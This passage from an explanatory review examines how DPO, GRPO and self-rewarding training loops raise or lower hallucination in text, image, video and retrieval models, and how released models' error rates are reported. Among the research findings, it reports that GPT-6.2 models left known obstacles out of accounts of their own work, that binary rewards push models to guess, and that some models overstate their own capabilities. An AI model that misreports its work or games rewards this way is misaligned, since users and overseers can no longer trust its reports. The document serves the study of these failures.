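With $\lambda$ set to 100 and $\beta$ at its common value of 0.1, such a pair starts with a weight of almost 1 instead of one half, and the weight falls to one half only when the gap in log-probability reaches 100. Training therefore keeps widening the gap for these pairs long after ordinary DPO would have slowed.

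The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | Factuality-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
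| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |

Standard DPO increased hallucinations in five of the seven models. The corrected version, which swaps labels and adds a margin, produced fewer hallucinations than standard DPO in all seven, and fewer than the starting model in all but Gemma-2-2B. Each change also helped on its own. On Qwen2.5-14B, swapping labels alone reduced the hallucination rate to 3.6%, adding the margin alone reduced it to 3.2%, and doing both reduced it to 0.8%.

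GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, apparently without consulting any documents. A false claim that it rates as true could therefore enter the training data as factual and also pass the final test. Chaduvula and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between its ratings and human ratings on a sample. They also tested Qwen2.5-14B on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which needs no judge. Accuracy was 50.0% before training, 47.2% after standard DPO and 58.5% after the corrected version.

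### When guessing pays

An answer key gives the clearest possible check, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse questions that have no answer, and that mixing unanswerable mathematics problems into the training data reduced this effect.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, found the same problem on factual questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of questions with known answers, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets. Without retrieved documents, the original model answered 32.1% of the questions correctly and 53.1% incorrectly, and abstained on 14.8%. After GRPO with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, it never abstained, and answered 36.7% correctly and 63.3% incorrectly. It gave about two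 extra wrong answers for each extra correct one.

Their remedy gives a reward of 0 for abstaining, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. The expected reward for guessing is then $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. This is better than the −1 for abstaining under the first reward but worse than 0, so under the remedy the model does better to say that it does not know. In general, if the reward for abstaining is $a$, guessing has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is above $(1+a)/2$.

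Wei and colleagues varied $a$ in training runs on CRAG, this time supplying the model with retrieved web pages:

| Reward for abstaining | Guessing pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 reduced correct answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. Raising it further to +0.5 reduced correct answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6 points. The thresholds roughly predict this, because the second increase discourages guesses with a 50 to 75% chance of being right.

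With GRPO, the incentive to abstain depends on how well the model answers each question. If six of eight sampled answers are wrong and two are abstentions, the average reward is −0.75, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. If four are right, two are wrong and two are abstentions, the average is 0.25, so abstaining becomes less likely. Both trends appear in the training curves. On questions that almost no method could answer, the trained model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest.

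Fixed labels for what a model knows work less well than the three-valued reward. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question before training and fine-tuned the model to say "I don't know" wherever none was right. It then abstained on 91.3% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, most of which it had been able to solve. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and solved slightly more than before. Adding the fixed labels to the three-valued reward did not help, which the researchers attribute to changes in the model's knowledge during training.

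A poor checker can also make a model abstain too often. Wei and colleagues used a language model to compare replies with the answer key. When they replaced it with simple rules, the trained model abstained on 96.4% of CRAG questions and answered none correctly. The rules presumably marked correct answers as wrong when the wording differed from the key, so the model was seldom rewarded for attempting an answer.

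The binary reward for long answers has a similar effect on short ones, because admitting ignorance contradicts no document and so earns a reward of 1. On GPQA, the model in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* abstained on 27.5% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 48.8%, compared with 48.2% before training, so it had learned to withhold doubtful answers without losing knowledge.

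### Four rounds with an answer key

Wei and colleagues also ran four rounds of DPO and measured factual errors after each one, which is rarely done. The figures are averages over the four question sets, with retrieved pages supplied.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 59% |
| DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% | 52% |
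| DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% | 50% |
| DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% | 42% |
| DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% | 51% |
| Online GRPO | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 30% |

In the first round, the model replaced wrong answers with correct ones. By the third, it was mainly replacing them with abstentions. The fourth round undid much of this progress: correct answers and abstentions both fell, and wrong answers rose by 11 points. Errors rose on all four question sets, so a quirk of one set cannot explain the increase. But all four sets tested the same trained model, and a second training run might have peaked in a different round.

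After three rounds, the gains appeared to be speeding up, but they later reversed. A judge that misses false claims is unlikely to explain the reversal, because the answers were checked against an answer key. Wei and colleagues think that repeated training on fixed batches fails to balance trying new answers with keeping what already works. Another possible cause is DPO's tendency to shift probability towards answers that no judge has scored. Online GRPO ended with far fewer errors than the best DPO round, but its correct answers were no more frequent than after the first or third DPO round.

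### Results under a different checker

A model trained against one fact checker may learn its quirks, so a fair test should use a different one. Chen and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to extract and verify claims during training and the original VeriScore models for the final test, so the gains are not specific to one checking model. But both versions use the same procedure and search engine, and a weakness in either would affect both the reward and the test.

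*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* provides stronger evidence for VeriScore as a reward. A different team used it to train different models and measured the results with its own claim extractor and verifier, and the error rate in biographies still fell from 76.2% to 51.7%. The binary reward passed a stricter test, because it had scored whole answers for contradictions, while the evaluation split answers into claims and looked for support.

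Short answers are easier to check consistently. When three judges from different developers scored the model trained with the three-valued reward, its error rates on CRAG were 19.4%, 20.2% and 18.2%, down from 43 to 45% before training.

Judges can disagree more about long answers. Wang and colleagues had two judges assess biographies that the DeepSeek model wrote from memory after training on support, detail and relevance. One judge found 15.6% of the biographies fully supported, and the other found 41.4%. Both found that training had raised the figure from zero, but they differed widely on how much.

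Few studies include human checks. Human evaluators confirmed the gains Tian and colleagues reported from retrieval-based DPO, but Chen and colleagues did no human checking, citing a cost of about $4 per answer. At that price, checking 200 answers from each of two models would cost about $1,600. Human checking is far too slow and expensive to use as a training reward, but it is practical for a final test.

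## Round-by-round results with a supplied image, video or document

When a model describes an image or answers from a passage, the prompt contains everything needed to check the answer. This makes errors easier to count than in biographies, and several groups have tracked error counts or closely related scores over two to nine rounds.

Image benchmarks mostly check which objects a model mentions when it describes an image. AMBER has 1,004 images, each with a list of the objects it contains. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of descriptions that mention at least one absent object, and its *coverage* is the share of listed objects that the descriptions mention. Coverage indicates how detailed the descriptions are, so if a model avoids errors only by saying less, both numbers fall. Object HalBench applies a similar test to 300 detailed descriptions.

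These tests do not measure whether a model recalls facts correctly. If a model reports a dog in a photograph of an empty street, the photograph contradicts the claim, and training can teach the model to use that evidence. When a model invents a composer's birthday, its parameters may contain nothing that contradicts the date. Judging is also easier with an image, because the judge can check a claim against it without outside knowledge of the subject.

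### Video answers that grew longer and less grounded

A supplied input helps little if the judge makes little use of it. In *ISR-DPO*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter video model for nine rounds of DPO. The first round used ready-made preference pairs. In the other eight, the model wrote two answers to each of 17,000 questions about videos, judged which was better and was trained on those preferences.

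In the plain version of this loop, answers grew longer over the rounds, as they do in text-only loops. In one example, the first-round answer is short and fits the video. The ninth-round answer also correctly refers to on-screen text, but adds irrelevant details and assumptions. Ahn and colleagues call this *verbosity hallucination*.

They blame two biases in the judge. It relies more on what sounds plausible than on the video, so it often accepts a likely detail that the video does not show. It also scores longer answers higher, and the effect compounds over the rounds. Once the model has described what is visible, any extra text has to come from what it has learned about such scenes. In the fabrication model, the bonus $b$ for detail is high and the detection rate $d$ is low.

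Their repair gives the judge a written description of the video, which the model writes itself and refines each round. The description contains no outside information, but it seems to focus the judge on the video. The judge agreed with human annotators on 75% of pairs with the description and 59% without it. Guessing would give about 50%. The winning answers also stayed shorter with the description.

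| Accuracy on questions about videos | Repaired loop, round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Plain loop, round 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActivityNet-QA | 75.6% | 81.6% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| WebVid-QA | 80.7% | 86.9% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| SSV2-QA | 48.9% | 53.1% | 54.7% | 54.3% |
| Average of seven question sets | 70.2% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 75.6% |

The repaired loop gained 5.5 points between rounds 1 and 5 but only 1.3 points between rounds 5 and 9. The plain loop gained 5.4 points in total, even though its answers were becoming less grounded. An accuracy test can miss unsupported sentences that surround a correct reply. The evidence that hallucination itself grew is weaker, because Ahn and colleagues did not count unsupported statements. It consists of the length curves, a few examples and comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the repaired model's answers.

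### Tying the judge to the image

Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, bring in an outside measurement. They score each sentence $s$ of a description with

$$R(s) = \lambda\,R_I(s) + (1-\lambda)\,R_T(s)$$

$R_T$ is a confidence reward, the probability that the model gives to the sentence. $R_I$ is the similarity between the sentence and the image, measured by CLIP, a separate model that represents images and text in a shared space. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. A fluent sentence about a dog that isn't in the image can score well on $R_T$ but should score poorly on $R_I$.

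After three rounds, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that mentioned an absent object had fallen from 48.8% to 21.0%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, it fell from 48.3% to 28.0%. Plain self-rewarding, with the grading instructions of Yuan and colleagues, also reduced it, to 24.0% for the smaller model and 37.0% for the larger. The opposite happened to biographies in the single-round experiment by Lin and colleagues. The results presumably differ because the judge here had the image.

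Plain self-rewarding does not always work this well on images. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar overall quality score on the same 7B model, and training reduced the share of answers that mentioned an object not in the image only from 54.5% to 53.1%. When the same judge checked individual claims instead, the share fell to 20.6%. Human evaluators agreed with 96.7% of the preference pairs from the claim-by-claim method and 66.7% of those from the overall score. Differences in training data and prompts may explain why Zhou and colleagues had more success with an overall score.

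The claim-by-claim method uses a language model to split each answer into claims and turn each claim into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does the clock read around 11:20?" A judge that sees the image answers each question. An answer's score starts at zero and drops by one for each claim where the judge assigns "no" a higher probability than "yes". On its own, this score would favor shorter answers, so Yu and colleagues discard pairs with very short winners until winners and losers differ in length by less than a word on average.

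The full method ran for four rounds of 4,000 prompts each. With a 34-billion-parameter model as the judge, the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on Object HalBench that mentioned an absent object fell from 54.5% to 10.5%. For a 12-billion-parameter model that used its own original version as the judge, the share fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. The judge therefore does not need to be stronger than the model it trains, probably because checking one claim against a picture is easier than describing the whole picture.

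Human evaluators found much more hallucination remaining after training than the automatic test did. On a mixture of descriptions and short questions, they marked 67.1% of the 7B model's answers as hallucinated before training and 44.5% after. The automatic test covers only common objects, while people also notice wrong counts, colours and positions.

When Yu and colleagues used human-written answers as the winners, 25.7% of the trained model's answers mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 10.1% when the winners were the model's own answers. Similarly, in the biography pilot by Lin and colleagues, more accurate winners from outside the model made it less accurate. The result from Yu and colleagues favours the broader explanation that outside text differs too much from what the model would write, because unfamiliar facts can hardly be the cause when the image is available.

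### Image loops measured after every round

*Beyond Human Data*, by Tan, Cao and colleagues, uses no judge. The model writes questions about unlabelled images and answers each one twice, once with the real image and once with an image covered in noise. It then revises the first answer using its own description of the image, and this revised answer is always treated as better than the second.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, use changes in the model's own probabilities. They begin with a warm-up, in which they fine-tune the model on 5,700 examples from a dataset of human corrections. In each round, the model writes five answers per prompt, which receive the score

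$$S = r_{\text{image}} - \gamma\,\max(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}})$$

Here $r_{\text{image}}$ is how much the latest round of training raised the answer's log-probability per token when the model sees the image, and $r_{\text{text}}$ is the same quantity without the image. The penalty weight $\gamma$ is 0.7. Suppose two answers both have an $r_{\text{image}}$ of 0.2. The first has an $r_{\text{text}}$ of 0.1 and keeps its score of 0.2. The second has an $r_{\text{text}}$ of 0.5, and its score drops to −0.01 because training raised its log-probability more without the image than with it. Chen and colleagues' text loop used a similar score without this comparison.

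| Run and measure | Original model | After warm-up | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, 7B: AMBER hallucination rate | 35.1% | – | 25.2% | 23.3% | 20.5% |
| Coverage | 51.8% | – | 51.6% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| IRIS, 7B: AMBER hallucination rate | 40.4% | 25.5% | 17.5% | 11.3% | – |
| Coverage | 50.1% | – | 51.9% | 51.1% | – |
| IRIS, 13B: AMBER hallucination rate | 37.2% | – | 20.2% | 18.0% | – |
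| Coverage | 50.3% | – | 53.7% | 52.2% | – |

The two 7B runs started from the same model, but their reported starting rates differ, so only the changes within a row are comparable. In the run by Tan and colleagues, a small part of the improvement may come from the model mentioning fewer objects. That cannot explain the IRIS results, because coverage was slightly higher at the end than at the start.

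The warm-up accounts for about half the total drop in the 7B IRIS run. Fine-tuning on human-written answers had made biographies less accurate, but describing a supplied image does not require the model to recall unfamiliar facts.

IRIS uses the image both in scoring answers and in its loss, where Li and colleagues add a term that makes the winning answer more probable with the real image than with a noisy one. Without this term, the hallucination rate after two rounds was 25.4%, no better than after the warm-up. Adding the term lowered the rate to 15.6% even when winners were chosen by $r_{\text{text}}$ alone, and to 11.3% with the full score.

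Progress was slower on MMHal-Bench, which includes questions about counts and spatial relations. The 7B model hallucinated on 59% of these originally, 50% after the first round and 50% after the second.

### Answers based on retrieved passages

*REFO* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to documents. Each of its five rounds uses 1,000 search queries, each paired with a passage. The model answers every query with and without the passage, and the answer written with it is the winner. Up to two further steps follow, in which the current model's answer is the winner and the previous model's is the loser. A separate detector scores how well the passage supports each answer, and pairs count only if the winner scores clearly higher.

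On NQ-Swap, whose passages contradict what a model is likely to have learned, the share of correct answers rose from 73.5% to 90.1% for Llama-3-8B, from 79.4% to 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.8% to 87.8% for Mistral-7B. On the hardest part of ConFiQA, another test with such passages, Llama improved from 33.7% to 74.0%, but Qwen only from 40.2% to 43.2%.

An answer counts as correct on these tests if it is faithful to the passage, even if the passage is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a passage gives the fourth season of the television series *Chicago Fire* 775 episodes, and a model that answers with the real number fails. Faithfulness therefore improves factual accuracy only as far as the passages are accurate. The same limit applies to using retrieval to check remembered facts.

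Wang and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that adjusts $\beta$ for each pair according to how strongly the model attended to the passage while writing the preferred response. It improved faster in the early rounds and did not decline over the five rounds.

### Reconstructing text from a model's activations

The longest curve with a rising and well-measured side effect comes from *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026). As a language model reads, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Zhao, He and colleagues trained a second model to reconstruct a short text from the activations at the end of that text. Comparing the reconstruction with the original reveals any invented details. Because some details may not survive in the activations, the task resembles recalling a half-learned fact more than image description does.

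A language model tries to answer one question about the gist of the text and one about a detail, using only the reconstruction, and then grades its answers against the original. These grades make up 70% of the reward, and the overlap in names and numbers makes up the other 30%.

The researchers ran up to six rounds of DPO and used separate validation texts to select the best round. Each cell gives the value before DPO, after one round and after the selected round.

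| Activations from | Reconstructed by | Information recovered (0 to 1) | Highly repetitive outputs | Mean length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.389 → 0.472 → 0.624 (round 4) | 1.5% → 10.8% → 36.6% | 29 → 41 → 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.458 → 0.511 → 0.608 (round 4) | 0.6% → 16.3% → 28.4% | 27 → 43 → 49 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.411 → 0.503 → 0.638 (round 5) | 0.5% → 2.0% → 30.3% | 28 → 30 → 49 |
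| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.473 → 0.523 → 0.587 (round 4) | 0.3% → 30.1% → 55.5% | 26 → 39 → 47 |

Most of the gain came in the first few rounds, but repetition within outputs kept growing even though Zhao and colleagues barred highly repetitive texts from being winners. Mildly repetitive texts may still have won, or DPO may have shifted probability towards outputs that no judge had scored. Outputs for different inputs hardly ever became identical, unlike in the majority-vote loops that collapsed into a stock answer. A stock answer scores poorly here because each reconstruction has to match a different text.

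Some details became less reliable even as more information was recovered. With Qwen3-4B as the reconstructing model, the overlap in names and numbers gradually declined over the rounds. In a test on one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text absent from training, four rounds of DPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for the main complaint from 0.38 to 0.51. But the share of answers with an invented patient name rose from 6% to 10%, and the share with roughly the right age fell from 49% to 27%. Earlier methods, which answer questions directly from the activations, invented a name in 87 to 99% of cases.

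### Steady gains, plateaus and reversals

The AMBER hallucination rate fell most steadily in the 7B IRIS run, by about a third in each of two rounds, which are too few to reveal a plateau. In the run by Tan and colleagues, the rate fell by 28% in the first round, 8% in the second and 12% in the third. Gains also shrank over the rounds in the video, CLIP-based and activation experiments.

One likely reason for the plateaus is that updates shrink as the winning and losing answers become alike, as the analysis in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* describes. In the CLIP-based loop, both descriptions matched the image better over the rounds, and their scores moved closer together. Zhou and colleagues argue that these harder comparisons strengthen learning, but shrinking updates fit the smaller gains better.

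The clearest reversal is in general ability. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation about images, the 7B IRIS model started at 55.7%, rose to 56.3% and 56.4% after the first two rounds, then fell to 53.2% after the third. The 13B model fell from 65.9% to 61.8% in its third round. Tan and colleagues' model fell from 2.40 to 2.33 on MMHal-Bench in round three, a change small enough to be noise.

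None of these loops shows a rebound in hallucination as large as the one in the fourth round of Wei and colleagues' text experiment. However, researchers often choose which round comes last. Li and colleagues present the second round of IRIS as their final model, Zhao and colleagues select a round by validation score, and REFO discards a further training step if its evaluation score does not rise. These are sensible ways to build a model, but they make published results less likely to show a late reversal.

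## Error rates in released models

Released models have been through far more training than most of those in the experiments above, but their developers often don't disclose how many rounds there were or what each one rewarded. For example, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra learned through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise its mistakes, but the card's account of training doesn't give the number of rounds or the rewards. A difference in error rate between two releases reflects everything that changed between them, not only preference training.

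### Reasoning models and their counterparts

Comparing two releases built on the same pretrained model comes closest to an experiment. Chen and colleagues tested two such pairs on the six long-form benchmarks they used for their own model. They compared the reasoning models QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1, which were trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, with their counterparts Qwen 2.5 32B and DeepSeek V3, which were not. Both Qwen models have 32 billion parameters, and both DeepSeek models have 671 billion.

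| | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (estimate) | GPT-4o prefers it to its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | 20 | – |
| QwQ 32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | 43 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | 25 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | 32 | 55.0% |

The estimates of unsupported claims are calculated from the precision and the number of supported claims on each benchmark. They are probably somewhat high, since the same calculation gives 27 unsupported claims for Llama-3.1-8B, while Chen and colleagues counted 22.

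Both reasoning models had lower precision than their counterparts on all six benchmarks, but for different reasons. QwQ wrote much longer answers, and by these estimates it made about 28 more claims per answer than Qwen 2.5, of which only about 5 were supported. R1 made only slightly more claims than V3, so length explains little of its lower precision. It made fewer supported claims than V3 and about a third more unsupported ones.

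GPT-4o still preferred the less accurate model in each pair. Its preference was strongest on Factory, where it chose QwQ's answers 75.7% of the time. QwQ's precision there was 13.9%, compared with 22.6% for Qwen 2.5, and its answers had no more supported claims (8.8, compared with 8.9). QwQ's answers may have been better in other ways, such as organisation. But a training loop with GPT-4o as its helpfulness judge would have pushed Qwen 2.5 towards answers like QwQ's.

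Developers train reasoning models differently, mostly by rewarding a correct final answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests, with no judge picking the more impressive of two biographies. Chen and colleagues suspect that factuality suffers because this training does not address it. In the fabrication model's terms, the reward includes neither a bonus nor a penalty for invented detail in a biography, so any change in the biographies is a side effect of training on something else. One possible side effect is that the model always commits to an answer, even when the question is unanswerable (the "hallucination tax").

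The two pairs are therefore weak evidence about helpfulness judges. They do show that an external check as strict as a mathematics answer key can fail to prevent errors in claims it does not cover. Reasoning before answering does not necessarily reduce accuracy, because Chen and colleagues' model also reasons first and became more accurate when they rewarded factual precision.

### OpenAI's figures since GPT-5

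OpenAI has published factual error rates for several generations of models, usually compared with an earlier one. Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) gives the figures from GPT-5's launch, and a blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), gives those for the next two versions. Claimer's *Public evidence library* covers GPT-5.5 Instant. Van Weelie's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) and *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) give the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

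| Models | Reported result | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 12.9% → 9.6% | Incorrect claims |
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 44% fewer | Responses with a major factual error |
| GPT-5 → 5.1 → 5.2, "Thinking" versions | 16.8% → 12.7% → 10.9% | Average hallucination rate |
| GPT-5.3 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant | 52.5% fewer | Hallucinated claims on medical, legal and financial prompts |
| GPT-5.3 Instant → GPT-5.5 Instant | 37.3% fewer | Inaccurate claims in conversations where users had flagged an error |
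| GPT-5.5 Instant → updated GPT-5.6 Sol | about 68% fewer | Responses with at least one factual error |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | about half as many | Mistakes in conversations where users had flagged an error |

The newer model has a lower error rate in every comparison, but the rows do not form a single curve. GPT-5 has a rate of 9.6% in one row, and its "Thinking" version has 16.8% in another. Joining the two series would make errors appear to rise between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, although both series show a decline.

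The reductions also can't be reliably multiplied together, because they use different units. The 68% counts responses, while the flagged-conversation figure and the final halving count claims or mistakes. Multiplying all three would leave GPT-6 Sol with a tenth of GPT-5.3 Instant's errors, but the choice of unit can change the result considerably. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the rate of incorrect claims fell by 26%, while responses with a major error fell by 44%.

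OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scores 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The benchmark appears in the alignment table, and the text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" on which Astra makes misleading claims about what it can do at one third of Sol's rate, which matches the two scores. The benchmark therefore apparently measures false claims about a model's own abilities, such as having a certain tool, rather than factual errors such as wrong birthdays, so its scores don't belong in this series.

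OpenAI tests Astra for factual errors about the world using conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged such an error. It measures whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings that allow little time for reasoning. OpenAI warns that the absolute error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the test consists of cases that tend to cause hallucinations.

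OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and the early signs for the new model are less favourable. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that developers complained of more hallucination, unstable behaviour and poor communication. These complaints are impressions from the first hours after release and don't provide a measured error rate. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions are failures of honesty about the model's own actions, and they can become more common even if its knowledge of the world doesn't change.

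### Size, pretraining and search

Larger models can store more facts, so a new release may make fewer errors simply because it is bigger. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that size helps mainly with obscure facts. DeepSeek V3, which has about 20 times as many parameters as Qwen 2.5 32B, was 13 points more precise on biographies (39.8% versus 26.5%). On the other five benchmarks, it led by at most 5 points and scored slightly lower on at least one.

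Later training can matter more than size. Llama-3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters, had an average precision of 45.0%, about the same as R1, with 671 billion, though it made fewer supported claims. When it reasons for longer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna matches the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the flagged conversations at about a hundredth of the cost. OpenAI does not give the models' sizes, but Luna is probably much smaller, given its price.

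Pretraining data is harder to rule out. If Kalai and colleagues' theory is right, better text could lower the error rate on arbitrary facts before preference training begins. OpenAI attributes Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and does not say how much each contributed to factual accuracy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* attributes the two cheaper models' gains to similar methods, so the contribution of each is unclear there too.

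Search changes the error rate without changing the model. *GPT‑5.2* reports that GPT-5.2's error rate falls when the model can browse the web. In the pilot by Lin and colleagues, retrieved documents made an unchanged pretrained model much more accurate. Comparing a model that can search with one that cannot therefore reveals little about their training.

### Abstention and answer length

A model can also lower its error rate by declining more questions. For example, the scores Kalai and colleagues report for GPT-5 imply that the answer-twice safeguard they tested cut wrong answers on SimpleQA from 44% to 14% of questions. That is 68% fewer errors with no training, the same reduction OpenAI reported between GPT-5.5 Instant and the updated GPT-5.6 Sol.

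Sol's improvement may have come from abstaining, but there is no way to tell from the table, which gives no abstention rates for any model. Some developers make caution an explicit goal. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a standard of honesty that includes not guessing when confidence is low. It reports that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure. A model trained to that standard should give fewer wrong answers even without gaining any knowledge, which still benefits users.

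Shorter answers also lower any measure that counts responses with at least one error. Van Weelie notes that OpenAI tuned the updated GPT-5.6 Sol for shorter, more direct answers, so part of the 68% reduction may come from brevity. Brevity is unlikely to explain all of it, because if the error rate per claim stayed the same, the number of claims would have to fall by at least 68%.

For Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, length is a less likely explanation. On the benchmark HealthBench, OpenAI reports average responses of 1,760 characters for Astra and 1,764 for Sol. On a version for clinicians, the averages are 3,185 and 3,228. These figures don't suggest that Astra generally writes less, though they don't come from the flagged conversations.

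### Tests and baselines that move

Some published scores have changed within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page and found that Astra's score on the internal hallucination benchmark went from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release, then back to 4.2%. Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Sol's score was about 2.9 times Astra's with the original figures and 4.7 times with the temporary ones.

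OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the set-up and the run. Variation of that size matters much more for a score of 4% than for one of 60%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also pointed out to Forlini that the system card omits the number of test items. A score of 4.2% on 200 items would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way from chance alone, compared with about 1 point on 2,000 items.

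The baseline model can change too. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, and the version in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the one available to developers. The Astra card's scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch. The launch page shows each model's best score across all levels of reasoning effort, and users may choose a different level.

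Testing models on conversations flagged for errors biases the comparison against the models that made those errors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, but on different ones, and the test contains only questions that the older model got wrong. The older model might repeat its error half the time, while the newer one is still wrong on 10%. The newer model would appear to make one-fifth as many errors, even though the two are equally accurate overall. The effect on Astra's lead depends on which models produced the flagged errors, and OpenAI identifies them only as "prior models".

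The two results for GPT-5.5 Instant suggest that the bias is not always large. If it dominated, the model should have improved more on flagged conversations than on the medical, legal and financial prompts, but it improved less. The test on flagged conversations has become OpenAI's standard hallucination test. It is the only one listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, and in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

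### Comparisons that hold up

Most of these objections do not undermine the comparison by Chen and colleagues. The models in each pair have the same size and pretrained base, and they answered the same prompts under the same checker. Differences in length account for some of QwQ's lower precision but little of R1's. Other parts of the training may also have differed, so the results cannot be attributed to the mathematics and coding rewards alone. The comparison covers models from early 2025, so it does not show whether newer reasoning models still have the problem.

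OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test of flagged conversations for the same report, so the comparison is fair in that respect. It supports the claim that Astra makes fewer errors on such conversations, though the way they were chosen may have biased the result. It cannot show which part of training was responsible for the difference. The same is true of the comparison between GPT-6 Sol and its predecessor.

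These results are evidence against the idea that a model must become less factual as its developer keeps training it. If some rounds of OpenAI's training added errors, larger models, better data, more abstention or other rounds of training more than offset them on OpenAI's tests.
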